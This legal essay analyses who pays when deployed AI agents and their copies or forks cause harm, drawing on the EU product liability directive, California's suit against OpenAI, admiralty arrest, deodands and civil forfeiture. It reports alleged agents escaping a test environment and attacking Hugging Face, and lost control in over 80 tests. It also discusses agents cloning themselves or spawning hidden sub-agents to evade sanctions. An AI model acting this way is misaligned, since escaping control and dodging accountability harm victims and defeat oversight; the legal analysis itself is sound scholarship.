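The most useful provision for copies is in the directive's preamble. A court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The provision is aimed at medical devices, so that patients don't have to wait for each implant to fail. Instances that run on the same weights are more alike than any two implants. Proof that a few of P's 40 instances are defective should therefore be enough for the rest, and it would strengthen a case for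 stopping the other 960. A fork is harder to place in the same series.

**Updates.** Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive treats a manufacturer as in control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that keeps its weights closed can change every copy, so it remains responsible for as long as it runs the service. Once D has published its weights, it can release a corrected file but cannot make P install it. Publishing shortens the period in which D is liable for new defects, though D remains liable for any defect that was in the weights when it released them.

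A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to victims by contract, and a member state may not cap it. Model licences often supply the weights "as is", with no warranty, but such a clause would not bind the households.

### Who answers for a fork

S retrained D's weights and now runs 200 altered copies. Under the directive, someone who makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the result or puts it to commercial use, becomes the manufacturer of a new product. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a modification has to meet two conditions:

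1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
2. It makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new way.

Teaching a household assistant to break into computer networks would probably meet both conditions. If S only improved the assistant's Portuguese, the change would probably fail the second, in which case S would owe nothing under the directive and D would remain the manufacturer.

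The reference to the risk assessment is awkward for published weights. D released the weights so that others could adapt them, and a thorough assessment would foresee many kinds of retraining. A change that D foresaw is not substantial, so D keeps the liability for it. D would therefore pass more liability to people like S by writing a narrow assessment, although a court might treat the narrowness as evidence of carelessness.

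S has a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who fits new seats in a car can easily show that the brakes were not involved. Such a separation is harder to show for a model, because full retraining can change every weight. Some methods that need less computation leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of adjustments, which would give S a stronger argument. S could also run the original and modified models on the same tasks. If both wipe data in the same circumstances, S can argue that the flaw came from D. The households could then argue that D's weights were a defective component of S's product and pursue D as well. A merged model raises the same question about two developers.

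All of this assumes that S is in business. The directive does not cover a hobbyist who runs 200 copies, and anyone the hobbyist harms would have to prove negligence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties not yet identified. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the agents' conduct as the company's own, referring to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It presents the attack as entirely foreseeable, and foreseeability is a concept from negligence law.

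California, however, bases its case on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. As part of its case, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 incidents publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

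California is asking the court to order the defendants to end the practices, remove the danger, return improperly obtained money and surrender profits. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but no damages for Hugging Face. The suit is therefore mainly meant to stop the conduct and deter others, and a victim who wanted compensation would have to bring a separate claim.

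The size of the penalty again depends on what counts as one violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If each of the roughly 700 attacking agents had committed one, the defendants would owe $3.5 million for the attack on Hugging Face alone. A court could also count misleading statements, or the people they misled, and reach a far larger sum. OpenAI would pay even the largest of these sums from its own funds, so the count affects the amount owed but not the choice of defendant.

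California has sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December, less than three weeks after California filed the suit, no court had tested the allegations.

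### What the households could collect

Suppose the worked example takes place in an EU country where the new law is in force, and the directive covers all $5 million of the loss. P owns $3 million, including the money in its 1,000 accounts. If P has no other creditors, a household that lost the average $125,000 would get $75,000 from P.

When several parties are liable for the same damage, the victims can demand the full amount from any of them. The households could claim all $5 million from D and leave D to recover what it can from P.

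| What the court finds | P owes | D owes | Households' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights were defective, and D published them commercially | $5 million | $5 million | None, if D can pay at least $2 million |
| The weights were defective, but the free software exemption covers D | $5 million | Nothing, unless it was careless | $2 million |
| The weights were sound, and P's instructions were at fault | $5 million | Nothing | $2 million |
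| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

In two of these four cases the households lose $2 million because P is too poor to pay it, and they would not recover any more if the agents were defendants. Whether D is liable makes the biggest difference, and that depends on where the flaw was and why D gave the weights away, not on how many agents there were.

### Where the rules run out

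The last row of the table reflects a defence in the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so D could not defend itself by showing that it had missed a published test. But no known method can reveal everything that a model may do, so D will sometimes have a good case. The households would point to the directive's preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. This passage and the defence are hard to reconcile, and courts will have to decide which prevails for AI agents. Member states may abolish the defence for specific types of product.

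When an agent is hacked, McCullagh finds that its developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Claimants sometimes ask a court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, but that usually requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the agent, and a successful hacker has taken some of that control away. He concludes that existing doctrines leave some victims without a remedy, and that legislatures should consider strict liability or compulsory insurance. The EU directive closes part of this gap, because under it weak security can itself be a defect and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited it.

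Harm during testing may fall outside the directive. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not placed on any market. Hugging Face is also a company, so it could not have claimed as a victim even if the model had been on sale. It would have to rely on national fault rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new legislation. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm, already provides a full rulebook.

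Injured people may also not know whom to sue. If S had put the altered model on the market anonymously, they could ask the distributor to identify a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. This rule gives commercial distributors a reason to find out who their suppliers are, but it doesn't help when a stranger downloads a file and runs it on rented machines.

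When the liable firms are insolvent or have ceased to exist, the directive permits member states to compensate victims from a special fund, preferably without using public money, but doesn't require them to set one up. After P is dissolved, the households may have only D to pursue. If the instance still running damages another home because of P's instructions, and the weights are sound, D will owe nothing either, and the only money connected to the harm will be whatever is left in the instance's account.

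## Suing the ship: liability in rem

A ship can do damage far from its owner, who may have no other property in the country where it happens. Admiralty courts therefore let claimants sue the ship itself, *in rem*, and collect from its value. An AI agent that keeps running after its deployer is gone leaves the people it harms in a similar position, and several scholars have proposed a comparable remedy.

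### From lien to sale

A claim usually starts from a maritime lien, a right over the ship that arises immediately from events such as a collision, a rescue at sea or a failure to pay the crew. Nobody has to register the lien, and it stays with the ship after a sale, even if the buyer didn't know about it.

To enforce the lien, the claimant asks a court where the ship is located to arrest it. An officer of the court takes custody, and the ship can't sail. The owner loses income every day and may also have to pay for the ship's upkeep in custody. Most owners therefore get the ship back quickly by offering security, usually a bond or an insurer's written promise to pay. The claim then continues against the security.

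*The Albert Dumois*, an American case published by Justia, followed this course after a collision with the *Argo* on the Mississippi in January 1897. After the court seized the *Dumois*, Anders Jakobsen of Norway appeared as its owner, denied negligence and asked to limit his liability. Appraisers valued the steamer at $30,000, and the court released it in return for a promise to pay. The *Argo*'s crew claimed for their lost clothing. The mother of a passenger who died sued Jakobsen personally, but the court treated her suit as another claim on the same security.

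If the owner offers no security, the court can sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of all earlier claims, and the claimants claim against the proceeds. The costs of arrest and sale come first. Crew wages, rescuers' rewards and collision damage generally rank next, ahead of a bank that holds a mortgage, and the owner's ordinary creditors share whatever remains. The details vary by country.

This ranking might be the most useful part of the procedure for the households in the worked example. Suppose P is liable for their $5 million loss, owes another $5 million to ordinary creditors, and has $3 million. Without a lien, every creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar, so the households receive $1.5 million. With a lien over all 1,000 accounts, the households would take the $2 million in those accounts first, then share P's remaining $1 million with the other creditors, for a total of about $2.4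 million.

### Why a ship can be sued

For much of the nineteenth century, American judges explained the procedure by treating the ship as the wrongdoer. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), a captain had used an armed merchant brig to attack other vessels without its owners' knowledge. The Supreme Court upheld the brig's forfeiture to the government, reasoning that the vessel itself was the offender, but let the owners keep their cargo. *The China* (1868) applied the same theory to compensation. New York law had required the steamship to take a local pilot, whose carelessness caused a collision, and the Court held the ship liable for the damage. In 1901, in a case about a French steamship, the Court held that an owner sued personally was not liable for the fault of a pilot the law had required, which meant that a ship could be liable when its owner was not.

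English judges came to see arresting a ship as a way of bringing its owner to court. The leading case is *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998), which began with a fire in a cargo of munitions for the Indian government. India sued the shipowner in an Indian court and won a few thousand pounds for the part of the cargo the crew had thrown overboard. It then pursued a claim worth millions in England by serving proceedings on another of the owner's ships. An English statute prevents a claimant from suing the same party twice on the same claim. India argued that the statute didn't apply because it had first sued a company and was now suing a ship. The House of Lords held that the owner was the real defendant both times, so India's claim failed.

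The choice of theory matters most when P has been careful. Suppose a court applies only fault liability and finds that P took every reasonable precaution. The households can still collect from the agents' accounts if the agents are the wrongdoers, but not if arrest is only a way of reaching P, who owes them nothing. The instance that survives P raises the same difficulty, since the English theory requires some person who would be liable.

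The theories also lead to different risks for an owner who defends the ship in court. In England, an owner who does so becomes personally liable for the claim, even if it exceeds the ship's value. American procedure lets the owner defend the ship without taking on that liability.

### Limiting liability to what is left of the ship

In 1851 Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act to encourage investment in American shipping. An owner may limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus its earnings from that voyage, if the accident happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge". For a company, this means roughly that its senior managers were not at fault. All the claimants share one fund in proportion to their claims, and more damage to the ship means a smaller fund. In 1935 Congress added a minimum amount per ton for deaths and injuries, but not for property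 claims.

Everything connected with the *Titanic* was lost except certain lifeboats, according to the Supreme Court's 1914 decision, available on FindLaw. The Titanic Inquiry Project's *Limitation of Liability Hearings* records that in October 1912 the owner gave security of $96,000 for those lifeboats and the voyage's earnings. A British claimant objected that a British ship should not benefit from an American limit on liability. Justice Holmes replied that Congress could decide how much anyone recovered in an American court. Claims exceeded $16 million, so the fund would have paid about 0.6 cents on the dollar. The parties settled in 1916 for $664,000, or about 4 cents on the dollar, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

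The most important recent test is the *Dali*, a container ship that lost power on 26 March 2024 and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Less than a week later, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability (Simpson, *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, 2026). The limit would have been about $43.7 million. In May 2026 they agreed to pay the state of Maryland alone $2.25 billion, more than fifty times as much (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026).

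The state decided to accept that sum after examining what the two companies could pay, including their insurance limits. The ship's value evidently mattered much less than the insurance and the risk that a judge would refuse to apply the limit. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, had already lost such a dispute. It sought a limit of about $27 million but paid $1.4 billion in civil and criminal fines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims' Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

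No court has yet decided whether the limit applies to the *Dali*. After late settlements, including those with the workers' families, Judge James Bredar indefinitely postponed a trial that was due to begin on 1 June 2026 (AP, 2026). By 25 August, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the 54 original claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. That day, Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss, including those of dockworkers who had lost work. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that the judge relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that requires claimants to have an ownership interest in the damaged property. Baltimore can still sue over a damaged water main, and the surrounding county can sue over its waterways and shoreline.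 Four cargo claims also remain.

A criminal case could still affect the limit. In May prosecutors charged two Synergy companies with offences including misconduct causing death and making false statements. Synergy Marine called the allegations inaccurate. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* gives the trial date as October 2027. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* reports that lawyers for Baltimore argued a conviction would conclusively rule out any limit.

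Maryland also plans to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, because federal accident investigators found it partly at fault for the loss of power. The ship's owner and manager sued Hyundai too, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed their suit. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that they are appealing. Hyundai's position resembles that of developer D, who built the weights but doesn't run P's instances. Neither selling the *Dali* nor seizing P's accounts would take anything from the builder, so a victim has to sue the builder personally.

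### Arresting an agent or its registration

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give the fullest version of the ship analogy in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own server, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Following maritime law, they would allow a judgment against the agent itself. A court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its core software.

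Leibo and colleagues see legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a legislature could make an agent liable for harm without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They rely on the theory that the ship itself is the defendant. English law has abandoned that theory, but it is the only one of the two that helps when an agent has no known owner.

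A court can seize an agent's capital much more easily than it can arrest its software. It can order a bank to freeze an account, as courts already do with people's accounts. Seizing one copy of the weights leaves the others running, and D's published weights have almost no resale value. A court could suspend an agent that runs on a closed model by issuing an order to the developer, but the developer is a legal person, so the agent doesn't need to be a defendant.

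Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent under sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, whereas people can't easily change their bodies and social ties. They compare this to a phoenix company, a new firm that carries on a failed firm's business without its debts. They would require agents to register before doing business, so that the asset a court seizes is the agent's registered title, its right to operate in the economy. Other registered agents would refuse to deal with an agent that had lost its title, and companies that supply models would check a list of sanctioned agents before providing service.

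They describe two ways of running such a register. One treats each agent as a separate individual, so a court would revoke the title of the agent that did the harm, and similar agents could keep operating. The other defines agents by their relationships, so an agent's supervisors, peers and later copies might also face restrictions. In the worked example, the individual version would stop the 40 instances but leave the other 960 running with the same flaw. The relational version could put all 1,000 under supervision, which is much closer to what the households need.

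Both versions depend on suppliers who can refuse service. Leibo and colleagues assume that the providers of the underlying models are already accountable, which is reasonable for closed models. For published weights like D's, banks, websites and server companies would have to do the checking, as they would with agent IDs.

American law already uses a register to allow lawsuits against something intangible, the internet domain name. Registrars originally gave each name to whoever asked first, and speculators bought names that matched famous brands in order to resell them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) recounts how courts, and then Congress in a 1999 statute, gave brand owners priority. The statute also lets a brand owner sue the domain name itself, *in rem*, when it can't find the registrant or bring that person before an American court. The suit is heard where the registrar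 or registry is located, and a brand owner that wins can have the name cancelled or transferred but gets no damages. In one such case, the London store Harrods sued sixty domain names.

The procedure works because one registry controls each name, and two people can't hold the same name at once. An agent's registered title could work the same way if enough businesses insisted on seeing it, but the weights could not, because their holders don't need a registry's permission to use them.

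### Agents without an owner

Fagan, a law professor in Houston, wants every agent to have an owner instead of being liable itself. He thinks giving an agent legal personality would not make it traceable. An agent that owned property could start other agents with no visible connection to it, let them do its work and secretly collect their earnings. It could avoid both liability and tax this way, just as a human owner could.

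Fagan's rule for an untraceable agent depends on where it runs. If it runs on a server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it, much as a landowner may own the bees that nest on the land. If it runs in a large public cloud, the hosting company has no special connection to it, so ownership should go to whoever first gains control, as with a wild animal. Fagan notes that laws against unauthorised access to computers would have to change before anyone could lawfully take control of an agent this way.

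He proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to the first person who captures or eliminates an agent that is harmful or not worth owning. He thinks simply declaring that the state owns all such agents would achieve little, because the state would still have to find them and would have less reason to hurry without competitors.

Copying creates two problems for this proposal. Capturing one instance gives no control over other instances of the same weights. And if the weights are public, someone could start a new instance, pretend to have caught it and claim the bounty. Whoever pays would need proof that the captured instance did the harm, which again requires reliable agent IDs.

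People also have little reason to capture an agent with debts. The instance that outlives P has at most $2,000 in its account, while each faulty instance in the example caused an average of $125,000 in damage. Nobody will come forward if the new owner must pay for past harm, but if the new owner need not pay, the victims lose even the $2,000. Maritime salvage offers a better arrangement, because someone who rescues an abandoned ship normally receives a reward out of its value and does not become its owner, so other claimants can share the rest.

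P's surviving instance may still have an owner. In England, for example, the Crown takes whatever property a dissolved company leaves behind, which would include the account. But some software has no owner, and an American court has considered whether such software counts as property.

In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The service ran on programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain, a record that thousands of computers maintain jointly, and its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of them. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could legally block only property, and that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could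 own them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The court was interpreting a sanctions statute, and other courts may define property more broadly. Its reasoning still suggests that "the weights", meaning every copy, wherever it is, could be a poor defendant, because D can't stop anyone from using them. A running instance is different because it needs a server that somebody owns and can switch off. The instance's account is also property by any definition.

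### Copies and sister ships

A ship is in only one place, so arresting it takes it out of service and gives the court something to sell. Arresting one instance of an agent does neither, because P can start another. As before, the value of the claim also depends on which instances count as the thing being sued. It is $80,000 if only the 40 that did the damage count, and $2 million if all 1,000 do.

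The closest maritime rule for copies applies to owners with several ships. Under a 1952 international convention, a claimant may arrest either the ship that the claim concerns or another ship with the same owner. England and many other countries have such a rule. The United States didn't join the convention, but American courts can use a different procedure to seize an absent owner's other property as security.

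For the purposes of arrest, sister ships are ships with the same owner, whereas shipbuilders use the term for ships of the same design. By analogy, P's other 960 instances would be sisters of the 40 because P runs them, but S's copies would not be, even though they come from the same weights. This seems right for compensation, since S did nothing to the households. It's less useful for safety, because the flaw is in the weights and S's copies have it too.

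Sister-ship arrest also fits only one of the two theories, the one in which the claim is really against the owner. If the ship itself is the wrongdoer, its sister has done nothing wrong, and a court has no reason to seize it. To reach the 960 innocent accounts this way, the households would therefore have to show that P is personally liable, and they could then claim the rest of P's $3 million as well. Arrest would still help them by freezing the money before P could spend it. But English law allows a claimant to arrest only one ship per claim, which for agents would mean a single $2,000 account, so a court would have to relax that restriction.

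Shipowners responded to the rule by placing each ship in its own company, so that ships under common control had different owners on paper. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the English Court of Appeal refused to treat ships owned by separate companies in the same group as sister ships. P could do the same by forming 1,000 companies with one instance each. A household harmed by one instance could then recover only the $2,000 in that company, unless a court was willing to disregard the separation between the companies.

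South Africa has gone further. Since 1983 its courts have been able to arrest an "associated ship", one owned by a company whose controller also controlled the company that owned the ship the claim concerns. A similar rule for agents would link the 1,000 accounts again, but someone would have to find out who controls each company. That is easy if P's name appears in a register and hard if P used anonymous companies.

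### Rebuilt ships and forks

A maritime lien survives repairs and replacement parts as long as the ship keeps its identity, so courts have had to decide when an altered ship becomes a different one. American courts have interpreted identity broadly. In 1922 the Supreme Court considered a shipyard's conversion of a barge for railway wagons into an amusement steamer. It treated the work as repairs to an existing vessel, which give the yard a lien, rather than construction of a new one, which does not.

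If courts treated retraining like repairs to a ship, P could not escape a lien by altering the weights of instances that had already done harm. The retrained instances would still have the same accounts and job. The analogy works because retraining changes existing instances without creating new ones.

A fork usually leaves the original in existence, so it is more like building a second ship from the same plans. A lien on the first ship does not extend to the second. Any lien over P's agents would therefore not cover S's 200 copies, even if S's retraining had not removed the flaw.

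It is hard to say whether a lien on a faulty instance would survive if P copied its memory and instructions into a new instance, gave that instance a new account and deleted the old one. A lien on a ship follows the ship to a buyer, even if the owner sold it to escape the lien. Here nothing would have changed hands, but the new instance could take over the work exactly where the old one stopped. Leibo and colleagues suggest a test for registers that treat agents as individuals. An agent is new if it starts from default settings, carries over nothing from an earlier agent and has its own cryptographic keys. P's replacement would fail that test because it has the old memory, so the lien could follow it.

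P could easily pass the test, however, by starting a new instance from D's original weights with no memory. That instance would be free of legal claims but have the same flaw. An order to stop the harm would have to cover every instance P runs on those weights, including those it starts later. A court can already give P such an order directly.

### What a deployer would do

The human check on deletions would remove a one-in-ten chance of the $5 million loss, so it is worth up to $500,000. If P's liability is limited to the value of the thing, as it may be under the 1851 Act, P will spend much less on the check.

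| What the households can collect from | Amount | Most that P would spend on the check |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 instances' accounts | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| All 1,000 accounts | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Everything P owns | $3 million | $300,000 |

A check that costs $100,000 would be worthwhile for P in the second and third cases but not in the first. P can also reduce the amounts at risk by transferring money out of the accounts every evening, whereas a shipowner can't remove most of a ship's value before an accident. If each account held only $100, the 40 accounts would yield $4,000 and all 1,000 would yield $100,000. P would then have no financial reason to spend more than $10,000 on the check, even if every instance counted. A lien that followed the money into P's main account would prevent this, but the claim would no longer be against the agents alone.

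Lost income could have a stronger effect than seizing property. Suppose each instance earns P $100 a day and customers refuse to deal with agents whose registration a court has suspended. Suspending all 1,000 for ten days would cost P $1 million, however little money was in the accounts. If the chance of an accident were one in ten, that threat alone would justify a check costing $100,000. Suspending only the 40 for ten days would cost P $40,000, and P could avoid most of that loss if it could register replacements the next day.

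Shipowners buy insurance partly because they need security at short notice when a court arrests a ship. P would have less reason to buy it, since it could abandon an instance with a nearly empty account. A registrar could require a deposit or proof of insurance before issuing a title. Deposits of $5,000 for each of the 1,000 instances would total $5 million, enough to cover the whole loss, but only if the households could claim against all the deposits together. If each deposit covered only the harm done by its own instance, the households could recover $200,000 from the 40 deposits.

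## Forfeiting the thing that did the harm: deodands and civil forfeiture

Arresting a ship raises money for the people it harmed, whereas forfeiture gives a harmful thing, or its value, to the state. Under old English law, an animal or object that had caused a human death was a deodand (from the Latin for "to be given to God"). Its owner had to forfeit it even if nobody had committed a crime or been careless, so a similar rule could apply when an AI agent does harm that nobody intended.

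### The inquest

After a sudden death, a coroner held an inquest with a local jury. The jurors decided how the person had died, whether an animal or object had caused the death and, if so, what it was worth. The owner then gave it up or paid the jury's valuation. Kirton-Darling writes in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* that historians don't know whether owners could choose between the two.

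The money went to the Crown, officially for charity. The Crown had granted lords of manors many of its rights to deodands, and Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), called this a perversion of the deodands' original purpose. Whoever held the right had a reason to apply it broadly. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a case from 1313 in which a merchant's servant drowned in a river while wearing a shirt with £50 of his master's money sewn into the lining. The local bishop's officials declared the money a deodand, and the bishop kept it until the merchant complained to the king.

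### The wheel, the cart and the horses

Anything that "moved to the death" was forfeit, and Blackstone explained how much of a cart this included. If a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a stationary cart, the Crown took only the wheel. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the Crown took the wheel and everything that moved with it and made the injury worse, including the cart and its load, because their weight pressed on the wheel.

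In 1845 Lord Campbell, who was trying to abolish deodands, told the House of Lords that if a passenger fell asleep on top of a stagecoach, rolled off and died under a wheel, the Crown could claim the coach, the horses and the other passengers' luggage. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Lord Chancellor added that if a cart overturned and threw a man under a passing hay wagon, both vehicles, both teams of horses and the hay were forfeit.

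Juries often ignored the lawyers' rule. In a 1377 case Butler describes, a mill killed a man, and the jurors took only the moving part, worth 3 shillings, and the miller kept his livelihood. Other juries found that only a cart's wheels had been moving. Juries could also choose a small object and price it high. When a drunken sailor fell from a mast in 1336, the jury blamed the rope and valued it at 10 shillings, more than a decent cow cost.

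Two deaths in 1825 show how much the choice mattered. When a carriage ran over James Wilson, the jury set a deodand of one shilling on the wheel, according to the local history site Crimes of the Centuries. When a coach ran over a hairdresser in London, the jury set £50 on the coach and its horses, as Kirton-Darling reports. There were twenty shillings in a pound, so the second deodand was a thousand times the first.

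Owners tried to avoid forfeiture, as a lawyer writing rules for AI agents might expect. In 1367 a shipowner sailed away before an inquest could seize his vessel. The Earl of Lincoln fled with a valuable horse, though he later had to pay its full price and a fine. In 1381 the House of Commons complained that the risk of forfeiture was discouraging people from building ships. Butler suggests the Crown kept the rule because it was lucrative and because occasionally waiving it made the king look merciful.

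### Sonning Cutting and abolition

Deodands had become rare, or at least small, by the time railways began killing people in large numbers. The first recorded railway deodand, in 1833, was £2 on a wagon and its sand. By 1840 juries were setting deodands of up to £2,000.

On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western Railway goods train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had put its third-class passengers between the engine and the heavy goods wagons, which crushed their carriages. Nine people died. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and carriages, blaming the company for where it had placed the passengers and for failing to watch the cutting properly. A second jury added £100 for a man who died in hospital. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, testified that the front was the safest place because another train might hit the rear.

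The money would have gone to Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor. After *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each, Palmer wrote to the paper to discourage their hopes. A court overturned both deodands on appeal. Palmer apparently received nothing, but Kirton-Darling notes that the company paid hospital bills for the injured.

Judges quashed many large deodands in these years, partly because juries were now using this old rule to penalize owners. As Campbell explained in the 1845 debate, a deodand legally applied only to accidental deaths, since a killing through gross negligence was manslaughter. But jurors set one only if they thought the owner was to blame. When they recorded negligence as their reason, they gave the court grounds to quash the deodand. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, had taken advice from the Attorney General before recording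 a £2,000 deodand against a railway company, and the judges still quashed it.

Families had no other remedy, because English law let people sue over an injury but not over a death. A careless railway company could therefore be better off if it killed a passenger than if it injured one. Campbell introduced two bills, one to abolish deodands and one to let families claim damages. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in April 1846 that a single railway company could muster eighty votes against the bills in the Commons. Lord Denman, a senior judge who supported both bills, called deodands "barbarous and absurd" but said they were the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct, which he thought a strong argument for letting families claim damages. The Commons passed both bills on 11 August 1846.

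Abolition made compensation harder for poor families to get. Stuart Wortley, a member of Parliament, had warned that they would lose a cheap and quick form of compensation and might end up suing penniless railway servants. They now had to prove negligence and financial loss in a civil court, which many could not afford to do. Kirton-Darling finds that workers did particularly badly because judges held that they had accepted the risks of the job.

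### What historians think it was for

Wortley could describe the deodand as compensation because the Crown sometimes gave the money to the bereaved. The hairdresser's widow received the £50. In 1833 a jury threatened a shipowner with a deodand until he agreed to support a dead man's widow. But families had no right to such money or support, and Campbell maintained that relatives got nothing.

Historians disagree about the deodand's original purpose. Blackstone thought the forfeiture partly punished owners for negligence, but he also accepted that a man would lose his sword if somebody else killed with it. Among the modern scholars whom Kirton-Darling discusses, Sutton thinks the deodand may have begun as compensation and gradually become pure forfeiture, while MacCormack thinks the evidence can't settle the matter. Bermann sees the deodand as a ritual in which a community recovered from a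 frightening death by identifying a culprit and casting it out.

Kirton-Darling doubts that jurors usually thought of the object as guilty, since nobody put it on trial. He sees the deodand as a flexible tool that let local people punish a company, bargain for safety or help a widow. That flexibility also made the deodand hard to defend, because no owner could predict what a jury would do.

### Civil forfeiture and innocent owners

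American governments still take property because of how someone used it. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and doesn't need to convict anybody. The US Code's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings* refers to an action "against the property", and generally requires the government to notify people with an interest in the property within 60 days of seizing it. Unlike deodand, civil forfeiture normally depends on a crime. If P's agents wiped the data by accident and no human meant them to, there may be no crime to base a forfeiture on.

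In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could take property from an innocent co-owner. Detroit police had caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car he owned jointly with his wife, Tina. A Michigan court declared the car a public nuisance, ordered its forfeiture and gave Tina nothing for her share, though she had known nothing about his conduct. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. It relied on cases going back to the early ship forfeitures, and reasoned that strict rules make owners careful and spare the state from proving that an owner was secretly involved.

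Justice Stevens replied in dissent that Tina Bennis could have done nothing differently, so the penalty could not deter her. He also warned that the majority's reasoning would let a state confiscate an ocean liner because one passenger had sinned on board. The majority answered that no Supreme Court case had gone that far and that it would consider such a case if one arose. Stevens would have asked what the owner mainly used the property for. Under that test, P would probably keep its 1,000 instances, which did lawful work except in 40 cases.

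Congress was already considering reform in 1996, when Representative Henry Hyde held hearings on a bill, according to the Department of Justice's *CAFRA Legislative History* (2000). The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act became law in 2000. Its central rule, also found in an earlier version of the bill, the US Congress's *HR 1658*, protects an innocent owner's interest in the property. Owners must prove either that they didn't know about the illegal use or that, once they learned of it, they did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop it. The Act covers most federal forfeitures but not those under state law, such as Michigan's.

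This defence would give P a strong reason to act after the first complaints. If P let the other 960 instances keep their permission to delete files, it could no longer claim to be innocent. The defence would give P much less reason to take care before any complaints, because a firm that never tests its agents can more easily say that it didn't know.

**Cryptocurrency** exists only as data, but governments can still take it through forfeiture. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice filed a civil forfeiture action against about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, which it linked to fraud run from Cambodia. A bitcoin is an entry in a shared ledger, and anyone who has the right secret key can transfer it. Officials seize coins by using the key to move them to an address that only the government controls, after which copies of the old key can no longer transfer them.

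Model weights have no such ledger, so a government that seizes one copy takes nothing from the people who hold the others. It could still seize an agent's cryptocurrency, but if all 1,000 of P's instances had the key, any of them could move the coins first.

### Orders to destroy a model

Since 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used a more direct remedy, requiring several companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to train face recognition software. Its settlement required it to delete the improperly used pictures and any model it had developed wholly or partly from them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

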